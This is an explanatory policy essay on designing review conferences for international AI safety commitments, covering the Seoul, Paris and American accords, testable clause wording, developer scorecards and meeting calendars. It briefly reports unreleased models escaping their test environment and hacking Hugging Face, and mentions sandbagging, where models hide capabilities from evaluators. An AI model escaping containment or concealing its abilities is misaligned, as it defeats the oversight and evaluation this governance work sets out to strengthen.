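# Review conferences for international AI safety commitments: how to design them, run them and judge whether they work

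## What a review conference is, and which AI commitments could come before one

A review conference is a recurring meeting at which the parties to an agreement, usually states, examine how each of them has carried it out. Typically, each party reports on what it has done since the last meeting, the others question it, and someone records their conclusions. Some treaties call this a review meeting. The best-known review conferences are those of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, whose members have met roughly every five years since 1975.

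Since 2023, governments and companies have promised to test the most capable AI models ("frontier models") before release, to let outsiders examine them and to tell others when something goes wrong. None of the main promises includes a review conference.

### Monitoring, verification, peer review and enforcement

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, four major developers agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, a British government body, test their systems before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

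Monitoring, in this case, would have meant keeping a running record of which models the four companies released, when, and whether the institute had seen each one first. It does not involve judging anyone. Verification means checking a party's statement against evidence that could show it to be false. If one of the companies had said it gave access in March, an examiner could have checked this against the institute's own log.

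In peer review, the other parties do the examining, rather than a court or an inspectorate. The other developers, or the governments at the summit, would have read the company's account, asked why access came late and recorded their view of the answer. Enforcement starts when somebody imposes a penalty, such as a fine or a ban on sales. The Bletchley promise was voluntary, so nobody could have imposed a penalty for breaking it.

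At a review conference, the parties review one another's conduct, using what monitoring and verification have found. They usually don't enforce anything there, although a regulator or a court may later rely on their findings. After the Bletchley summit, a news outlet did the monitoring, and the three companies did not have to explain themselves at any meeting. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, given the problems with access, the department replied that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

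Anyone designing such a meeting has four main models to copy:

- In a political conference the parties debate the state of the whole agreement and try to adopt one document that all of them accept, as the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do.
- In peer review of national reports each party files an account of its own conduct and answers questions from the others, which is how states review one another's nuclear power safety.
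- In expert review specialists check the reports against agreed rules, as technical teams do with the greenhouse gas figures that countries file under the Paris Agreement on climate.
- In an audit or inspection outsiders go to the site or the records and look for themselves, as inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear plants.

Many working systems combine two or three of these. Inspection relies least on the reviewed party's own word, so states and companies will probably resist it.

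### What governments and companies had promised by December 2026

Most of what a review conference on AI safety could examine is in five texts. Two of them, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and an American accord of September 2026, contain promises made only by companies. The other three are an appeal by heads of government, a declaration in which both states and companies took on tasks, and a request from the UN Secretary-General.

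Later texts still build on the Seoul commitments. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records further companies joining up to 7 February 2025. AGORA's database entry, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), summarises the commitments as three outcomes. The companies were to identify and manage severe risks, be accountable for doing so, and be open with outsiders about their methods. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out which risks it would treat as intolerable and how it would respond to them, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Most later commitments had no such deadline. But nobody was given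 the job of reading the frameworks and judging whether the companies kept to them.

The American accord is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, President Trump signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026 with six technology executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

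Each company promised four layers of control. It will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. It will give an internal team the authority to check that those controls work, and hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to check them too. A committee of independent board members will receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

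That is a fairly elaborate form of review, but it takes place inside one company at a time. The auditor reports to the board of the company that chose it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signers named no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore each receive a clean audit after quite different examinations. The signers did agree to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, but nothing obliges one company to show another how it has behaved. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* adds that no law or regulation backs it. Trump also said that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't name any members or explain how it would work.

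A week earlier, on 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway had launched the heads of government's appeal, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the official count in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). There were more leaders than countries because two Finns signed, as did the president of the European Commission. The list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted.

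*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) consists of three requests. The leaders who signed it want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. And they want UN member states to look into a new international body that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A review conference would have little to review here, because the signers ask things of others and of governments in general, and none of them commits to doing a particular thing by a particular time. The third request does show that twenty governments want verification to be possible. The next day Trump told the UN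 General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

States and companies both took on tasks in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France brought about at a meeting on 9 November 2026. Accounts of who signed it conflict, even official ones. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies. The Canadian prime minister's office named six states and ten companies, and its list appears in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.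 Four civil society organisations also signed.

The Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI and adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its states were probably copied from the attendance list. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Macron's office said that the leaders of eight other countries took part in the meeting, and those eight and France are the nine states on the Dutch list. Six states and ten companies is therefore the better count for 9 November 2026. That count soon went out of date because the Call is open to new signatories. By 23 November, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, as reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The 18 leaders may represent fewer than 18 states, since the Call for Control has two Finnish signatures.

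The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call on 9 November, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Only Anthropic and OpenAI had by then signed both the American accord and the Paris Call.

Under the Paris commitments, everyone who signed, whether policy maker, researcher or developer, promises to help set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They promise to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the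 risk". Policy makers also promise to offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The signers are more tentative about incidents. They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of exploring whether some mechanism for cooperation would help. They list verification among the matters on which the world urgently needs results, but set no deadline, reporting duty or meeting to review progress. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, says such a statement will never work without people to do the follow-up, "because it hasn't worked before". He does not object to the content.

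The last of the five is only a request. On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He wants coordinated testing, basic transparency rules and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. No state has signed anything as a result. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the summit's closing declaration as a political appeal and found no sign of support from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term. Still, the framework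 is the most natural place for a review clause, because nobody has drafted it yet.

A conference that met tomorrow would thus mostly review commitments from the Joint Commitment and the developers' part of the Paris Call. Some of these are easy to check, such as whether a company has an independent board committee. Much of the rest would need rewriting before any evidence could show whether it had been met.

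### Why states and companies need different reviews

If the states behind the Paris Call held a review conference, none of them could say whether OpenAI had built the shutdown mechanisms it promised. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the United States did not sign. Of the six states that signed on 9 November, only Canada and France are home to companies that signed with them (Cohere and Mistral AI). Norway could report fully and honestly on its own laws and testing capacity, but delegates would learn nothing from that about the models that prompted the Call.

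A state can answer only for what it can require of its developers. It can pass a law, set up a regulator, demand documents and punish a breach, and other states can fairly ask whether it did those things. But the company trained the model, and the state may know little about how. So a review of a state is mostly about its laws, its powers and how it used them, while a review of a company is about facts such as whether and when an evaluator saw the model, and what the company did with the result.

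States without developers of their own have some influence over foreign ones because they control access to their markets. Macron argued at the time of the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they may sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers like her government to have the right to switch off what they have bought. A state could report on how it uses such powers, but they apply to models for sale and have much less effect on a model that a company is still training, or uses only on its own premises, in another country.

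If companies reviewed one another without governments, one difficulty would be coverage, because a company's promise binds at most that company. A law in the host state (the state in whose jurisdiction a developer works) can bind every developer there, including future ones. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that broadly welcomes the Joint Commitment, asks what would happen if a new laboratory appeared tomorrow and declined to follow an accord it had never signed.

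The other difficulty is that the consequences of a bad result are unclear. The Cato Institute notes that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that broke a public promise. But the accord leaves open who decides whether controls are "robust", what the penalties are, and whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action, and a review by fellow signers would not settle these questions.

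Governments can also be unreliable reporters, because some of them want their own developers to win. Shortly before it signed the Paris Call, the Canadian government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, Global News reported. Canada may well be candid about Cohere, but a reviewer with no other source would be relying on an investor's account of its own investment. The same problem will arise wherever a state regards a developer as a national asset.

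Reviewing a commitment about frontier models therefore means questioning both the company and the state. The company has to show what it did, and the state has to show that it required the company to do it, had some way of finding out whether it had, and acted when the company fell short.

### The example agreement

No existing text on AI safety commitments has a review conference attached, so the worked examples use an invented treaty among 20 states. Four of these are host states, with ten developers between them. Only the states are parties, and the developers are bound through the laws of their host states. The other sixteen states accept the same duties, which would begin to matter in practice once a developer set up in their territory. Until then, they mainly read the host states' reports, question them, and live with the consequences of what the host states allow.

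In this invented agreement, covered models are those that are capable enough, or took enough computing power to train, to fall under its terms. Each state makes three commitments.

**An outside body must evaluate every covered model before the developer releases it or uses it internally.** The leaders who signed the Call for Control asked for testing before deployment. The invented text also covers internal use because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models were among those that broke out of their testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

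The host state could commit to reporting each serious incident to the other parties within 15 days. The Paris Call refers only to "timely" information, which gives a reviewer no deadline to check reports against.

**The host state would have to notify the other parties before a training run above an agreed size begins.** In a training run, a developer produces a model by passing very large amounts of data through it on many computers at once. The size of the run is the amount of computation it uses. None of the 2026 texts includes this commitment. The closest is the Call for Control's idea of convening states when models cross capability thresholds, but by then the model already exists.

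The incident commitment shows how the two sets of questions differ. Suppose that in one of the four invented host states, a model under test breaks into another firm's computers on 1 March. If the deadline is counted from the event itself, the report is due on 16 March. If the developer says nothing until 20 March, the host state will have missed the deadline before it learns of the incident. The other parties would then want to know whether the state's law required the developer to report, how quickly, and what the regulator did when it found out. If instead the developer told its government on 3 March and a ministry did nothing about it until April, only the state would have anything to explain.

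## Wording commitments so that compliance can be checked

In the incident example, the other parties can work out who was late because the commitment names the host state and gives it 15 days. To judge any commitment, a reviewer needs to know who must act, what they must do (or what limit they must respect), what the deadline is, which test decides whether they did it, and who holds the evidence.

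The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit comes close to providing all five. It gives an actor, an act and a date, and the evidence is public. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could therefore name six companies that had promised a framework and published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still showed no framework from Mistral or from Zhipu (by then called Z.ai).

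The promise does not include a test of whether a framework is good enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers define risk tiers and thresholds differently and plan their evaluations at different intervals. Two companies can therefore each follow their own framework while doing quite different things.

Drafters easily forget to specify who holds the evidence of compliance, because a commitment seems complete without it. If the only record of a test is on the developer's servers, the text has to require the developer to keep that record and show it to someone. Otherwise, reviewers can only ask the developer whether it ran the test.

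### Process, results and restraint

Promises to publish a framework, test a model or report an incident are promises about process. A reviewer can usually determine whether a party did what it promised, did it late or didn't do it, but not whether anyone is safer as a result. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised a review by outsiders about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A favourable review would have shown that Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether they were the right ones.

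A promise about results, such as keeping the risk of catastrophe below some level, is closer to what the public cares about, but reviewers can seldom confirm that a developer has kept it. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether companies defined acceptable risk in a way an outsider could verify, and all twelve scored below 25%. Even a precise figure would not help much, because no existing test can show that a model stays below it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the British AI Security Institute's own view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A reviewer might find after an accident that the developer had broken its promise, but until then could report only that nobody had found a breach.

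Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Drafters could therefore replace "keep the risk low" with "release without extra safeguards only models that fail this test", which a reviewer could check. This assumes that the model did not hide what it can do (known as "sandbagging").

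With promises of restraint, meaning promises not to train or release a model under stated conditions, the difficulty is usually in judging whether the conditions were met. Meta's framework, for example, set its threshold at models that "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so to find a breach, a reviewer would have to know what every rival model could do. Where the conditions are clear, a single release can be enough to show a breach, but a forbidden training run is harder to spot because it happens out of sight.

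The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only one that several companies in several countries would begin together on verifiable terms. They did not say what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide, so no reviewer could find a company in breach.

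### Three clauses of the Paris declaration, rewritten

The Paris Call, whose text the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, has two qualifiers in its clause on outside evaluation, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that allows no outside evaluation can say it did not think it appropriate, and a reviewer has no basis for disputing that.

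Drafters could delete the qualifiers, though some companies might then refuse to sign. Or they could keep the discretion but require developers to explain each exception in writing before the release. Reviewers would then at least see how often a developer claimed an exception, and why.

The left-hand column below quotes the declaration. The dates and periods in the middle column are illustrative.

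| Paris declaration | Version that a reviewer could check | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers support evaluation by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | At least 30 days before releasing a covered model, the developer gives an evaluator from an agreed list access to it, or files its reasons for not doing so | The evaluator has the access record; the secretariat has the filed reasons |
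| Developers "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control" | By 30 June 2027, and every year after that, the developer shuts down a running covered model within one hour while an outside evaluator watches | The developer has the system logs; the evaluator has notes of the drill |
| Signers "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" | Within 30 days of a covered model's release, each signer that evaluated it publishes a common form listing every test, and gives a reason for each result it withholds | The form is public; the signer has the withheld results |

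Each rewritten clause requires more than the signers agreed to, and some probably signed because the original wording was loose. Even a precise test leaves some questions open, since a drill shows only that the shutdown mechanism worked that day, with staff who were expecting to use it.

### The example agreement, made testable

The invented agreement's three commitments need the same treatment. Because only states are parties, each commitment has to cover both what the host state does and what it makes its developers do.

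| Invented commitment | Who must do what, and when | Test | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | The host state requires developers to wait for an evaluator's report before they release a covered model or use it internally | Is the report older than the release, and older than the first use outside the team that trained the model? | The evaluator has the report; the developer has the usage records |
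| Incident reports | The developer tells the host state within 5 days of discovering a serious incident; the host state tells the other parties within 15 days of that discovery | Compare the dates of discovery, of the developer's report and of the state's report | The developer, its regulator and the other parties each have one date |
| Notice of large training runs | The host state notifies the other parties at least 30 days before a run of more than 10²⁶ operations begins | Compare the date of the notice with the start of the run, and the planned size with the actual size | The developer and the data centre have the computing records |

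If the developer notices the hypothetical break-in on 1 March, the day it happens, it now has until 6 March to tell its government. If it waits until 20 March, the dates will show that the developer missed its deadline before the state missed its own on 16 March.

The parties could still argue about when the developer "discovered" the incident. California's law gives developers 15 days from discovery. New York's gives them 72 hours, which can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. New York's wording is the better model because a company cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion.

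"Serious incident" needs a definition too. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the California and New York laws cover a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The invented break-in hurt nobody, so no one would have had to report it under that part of the definition.

The evaluation commitment obliges developers to wait for the evaluator's report, but it would let them release a model that the evaluator had found dangerous. Preventing that would require a promise not to release such models, which the host states would find much harder to accept.

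### How developers scored on earlier promises

Researchers have already tried to score companies against commitments that were not written to be scored. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that fifteen companies made in 2023 and Apple joined a year later. They split the text into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then looked for answers in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

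Two of the researchers used the same rubric to score separately whether each company had kept its commitments, and they agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. They attributed the disagreements, about a quarter of the total, partly to uneven documentation and partly to the wording of the commitments. For example, Meta got the point for an excerpt about protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

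The companies did best, with an average of 92%, on marking AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them. But half of the sixteen companies made no models that generate sound or images, and passed automatically. In the example agreement, the sixteen states without developers would pass most tests in the same way. A reviewer should record "not applicable" in these cases so that automatic passes don't inflate the compliance the conference reports.

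The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Wang and colleagues give two averages, 17% and 23%, because Palantir gets zero in their introduction and full marks in their table of results. Either figure may reflect secrecy as much as weak security, since the researchers scored missing evidence as zero and a company that guards its weights well has some reason not to publish how.

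Several groups have tracked the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the frameworks that companies have published. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported in February 2025 that most of the sixteen original signers, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not done everything they promised.

Stelling and colleagues went much further into the texts. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave lower marks for phrases like "may consider". Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best clause any company had written on each point would have scored 54%. Most companies could therefore have promised a good deal more by copying their competitors. (SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped to write the framework that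 came third, by the Emirati company G42.)

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the method penalises companies that let others adapt their models. It also reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. That doesn't make the grades wrong, but it makes a bad grade easier for a company to dismiss.

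Scorers can use public documents to detect a missing framework, a weaker verb or a broken promise about something the public can see. They found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" between two versions of its framework in 2025, and that it released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a published summary of a model and its test results), although it had promised to share its evaluation results.

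Outside assessors cannot see what happens inside a company. The institute records that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its framework, but the source is Anthropic's own survey response. The institute admits that it has to take official reports as truthful and often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. People who score companies' documents also struggle to judge quality. Under the method of Stelling and colleagues, a company earns points for promising an outside audit even if it then picks an auditor without the expertise to do one.

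Rankings also depend on what the scorers count. Stelling and colleagues, who assessed only the frameworks, gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a tracker whose scores also cover things like safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

### When precise tests go out of date

Precise tests become outdated. The hypothetical duty to give notice of training runs uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a dangerous model will eventually fall below any fixed threshold. Experts also disagree on where to set the threshold initially. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Heim and Koessler, whom they cite, would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months.

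Precise tests also encourage compliance in form only. If the test is whether the evaluator's report predates the release, a developer can hire a friendly evaluator, give it two days with the model and file whatever it writes.

The usual solution is to put the duty in the agreement itself, which the parties can change only by amendment, and the figures, lists of tests and forms in a technical annex, which a smaller body can update. In the invented treaty, the main text would contain the duty to give notice, and the annex would contain the 10²⁶ figure. The European Union's AI Act already does roughly this by letting officials revise its computing threshold. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would have states meet at least once a year to reconsider the figure.

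This is the right structure, but whoever controls the annex can make the duty ineffective without amending it. If the parties raised the figure to 10²⁹, host states would still have a duty to give notice but might have nothing to report.

Safety frameworks show how this can happen, because companies often update them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of frameworks from seven developers. Leaving aside newly added commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where the company had published an account of its revision, 64% of all material changes were "silent", meaning that a reader could not have learned from the account both that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a change counts as disclosed whenever the account mentioned that general kind of commitment.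 Language models did much of the classification and no second person checked it independently, though other models that repeated part of the work got similar results.

One of the changes is the kind an annex would allow. Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The company's announcement of the next version described its capability levels as "sharpened". That version kept the threshold but dropped the doubling and referred only to "historical rates", so nobody could measure the threshold any more.

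A company edits its framework alone, whereas the parties to a treaty would edit the annex together, which should make the annex harder to weaken quietly. That could still happen in the example agreement, where sixteen states would depend on the other four and their developers for advice on the figure. Requiring every party to agree to an update would let one host state keep an outdated figure in place, but host states may prefer not to join if a majority can decide.

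Zhu proposes requiring a list of every changed commitment that states whether each became stronger or weaker. California's law requires only a justification of the changes, and the European Union's code of practice calls only for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A marked-up copy of the text also helps a great deal. In the one such revision that Zhu traced in full, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries published with it missed two.

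Reviewers should also judge conduct by the annex in force at the time. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them, so a reviewer who had only that text would not have known to ask about them.

Updating the annex will not prevent a developer from using a friendly evaluator, whose two-day report would still pass a test that checks only dates. The parties can require evaluators to come from a list that developers do not control and set a minimum period of access, but someone still has to read the report and judge whether the evaluation was any good.

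## Setting the calendar and the triggers for extra meetings

The calendar determines how soon anyone reads that evaluation report. Existing agreements hold full reviews every three to six years, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

| System | Interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five years | The 1968 text required one conference after five years and left later ones to the parties. When they made the treaty permanent in 1995, they made the five-yearly conference permanent too |
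| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Three years | The convention sets this as the maximum. Every party reports, and needs months to answer written questions |
| Biological Weapons Convention | About five years, with the next conference due by the end of 2027 | The text required one conference, partly to take account of new science. The parties have since agreed on each later one |
| Paris Agreement | Five years for the review of collective progress (next in 2028), two years for each country's report | Countries can use the review when they write their climate plans, also due every five years |
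| UN human rights review | About four and a half years | The UN has 193 members and reviews about 42 a year |
| Financial Action Task Force, which assesses controls on money laundering | Six years for the round that began in 2024 | Assessors visit each country. The previous round took about a decade, so the task force shortened the cycle |

Parties don't always keep to these intervals. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety held a review meeting in 2017, but the pandemic delayed the next one until 2023, when they combined two review meetings into one.

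### How long a breach waits

T is the length of the cycle, and L is the time between the deadline for reports and the meeting. If a breach is equally likely on any day of the cycle and the party admits it in its next report, an average of half a cycle passes between the breach and the deadline, and L more passes before the meeting. The mean delay from breach to meeting is therefore T/2 + L, with a minimum of L and a maximum of T + L.

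According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), reports were due on 1 September 2025 and the meeting opened on 13 April 2026, so the gap between them, L, was about 7.4 months. Adding half of the three-year cycle (18 months) gives a mean wait of about 25 months, and adding the full cycle gives a longest wait of about 43.

Parties that already know of a breach can shorten the wait a little. The deadline for written questions was 15 December, so a breach raised in a question would have waited about 22 months on average. Raising it from the floor at the meeting would still have meant an average wait of 18 months. A breach may never come up if the party responsible leaves it out of its report and nobody else notices it, and thirteen of the 98 parties filed no report for 2026.

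The leading AI developers released new models every few months in 2026, and sometimes faster. At one release a quarter, a developer would have released eight more models in the 25 months before delegates discussed a breach involving the first. If the nuclear safety calendar had applied to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, the next review meeting would have opened on 9 April 2029, 33 months later.

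The invented agreement is much smaller, so its cycle and lead time can both be shorter. The table gives the mean wait in months.

| Cycle | Reports due 7.4 months ahead | Reports due 2 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 25.4 | 20 |
| One year | 13.4 | 8 |
| Six months | 10.4 | 5 |

A half-yearly cycle doesn't really work with the nuclear lead time, because each report would fall due before the parties had discussed the previous one. The drafters should cut the lead time first. Cutting it to two months would shorten the average wait before a breach is discussed by more than five months without adding meetings, though small delegations would have less time to read and translate. Moving from yearly to half-yearly meetings would save three months and double the number of meetings. A yearly meeting with reports due two months ahead seems about right for the example agreement, but a breach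 would still wait eight months on average, long enough for two or three new models to come out.

### Shortening the wait between conferences

One remedy is to collect reports every year and hold the full review less often. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention do this, exchanging declarations each year about matters such as their high-containment laboratories. In the example agreement, yearly reports would inform the other parties of an admitted breach within six months on average, but the host state would not have to answer questions about it until the next meeting.

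A standing working group can ask those questions sooner. If it consisted of eight of the 20 invented parties, met every two months and received papers two weeks before each meeting, the average wait would be about six weeks. The difficulty is that all four host states would expect seats, and would then make up half of the group that examines them.

Incident notices work faster still. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, and Sam Altman of OpenAI urged rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The invented agreement already requires such notices. But a developer that quietly skips an outside evaluation may cause no incident, so nobody would send a notice. Yearly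 reports and meetings are still needed for such breaches.

### Meetings called when a threshold is crossed

The Call for Control proposes that states meet when models cross capability thresholds but, as Hindustan Times pointed out, leaves the thresholds to later negotiation. It also does not specify who would decide that a model had crossed one.

A computing threshold is the easiest to apply, but it could trigger too many meetings. In the example agreement, if every notice of a large training run triggered a meeting and each of the ten developers began three such runs a year, delegates would meet 30 times a year. A capability threshold would produce fewer and better meetings. The annex might specify that a model crosses the threshold if it can break into a well-defended network without human help. The developer and its evaluator would know the result first, and both might have reasons to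 withhold it, so the agreement should require the evaluator to tell the secretariat when it tells the developer.

Someone also needs the power to call the meeting. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a single party can demand a consultative meeting, and in 2022 Russia did so over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. The parties met within about ten weeks but reached no agreement. An AI agreement with the same rule would let a host state call a meeting whenever a foreign rival released a strong model. After a few such meetings, governments would probably stop sending experts.

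The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety chose a stricter rule, which requires a majority to support an extraordinary meeting. This makes frivolous meetings unlikely, but it does not guarantee that a meeting will happen quickly. The parties agreed to hold one a month after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, but it did not take place until August 2012.

The Security Council moved faster over AI. France, which held the Council's presidency in September 2026, convened the meeting at which Bengio and Altman spoke about two months after the Hugging Face attack. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, but not a decision to hold a meeting. However, the Council had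 no national report to examine, and OpenAI had no duty to explain itself there. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned at the meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

A government that takes this view has several ways to block a threshold meeting. It can hold back the test result, dispute that the model crossed the threshold, vote against meeting, or stay away. An agreement can make the first three harder. In the example agreement, any seven of the 20 parties could call a meeting, and the secretariat would have to call one when an evaluator reported a crossing. Under these rules, the four host states could not prevent a meeting or call one by themselves. The meeting would open within 21 days and deal only with the event that prompted it, which would discourage parties from using it to air other grievances.

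None of this would compel a host state to attend. If it stayed away, the other parties could still record the evaluator's findings, but they would learn little about what its government intended to do.

### The draft superintelligence treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has an unusually detailed calendar for an AI treaty proposal. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and create an agency to enforce the ban. The draft is meant as an illustration, and it describes many of its figures as guesses.

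The review clause in *Article XIV* would require the parties to hold a conference in Geneva three years after the treaty enters into force, and another every three years, to review whether the treaty's purposes "are being realized". The wording closely follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, with three years in place of five.

The clause sets no deadline for national reports, so the lead time, L, is unknown. With no lead time, the average delay between a breach and the review conference that considers it would be 18 months. With the nuclear lead time, it would be 25 months. A state that began a forbidden training run the day after a conference could finish it and several more before the next one. This schedule would be poorly suited to policing a treaty whose drafters think that one breach could end human life.

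But under the draft, other bodies would do most of the policing. All the parties would meet at least once a year, and in special sessions "as required", to consider compliance matters that a 15-member Executive Council had reported. A matter would wait an average of six months for a yearly session, plus any lead time. The Council could also approve a challenge inspection by majority vote at any time. Where delay would pose a security risk, the agency's Director-General could change the computing thresholds at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and if Council members could not agree within 24 hours, they would vote.

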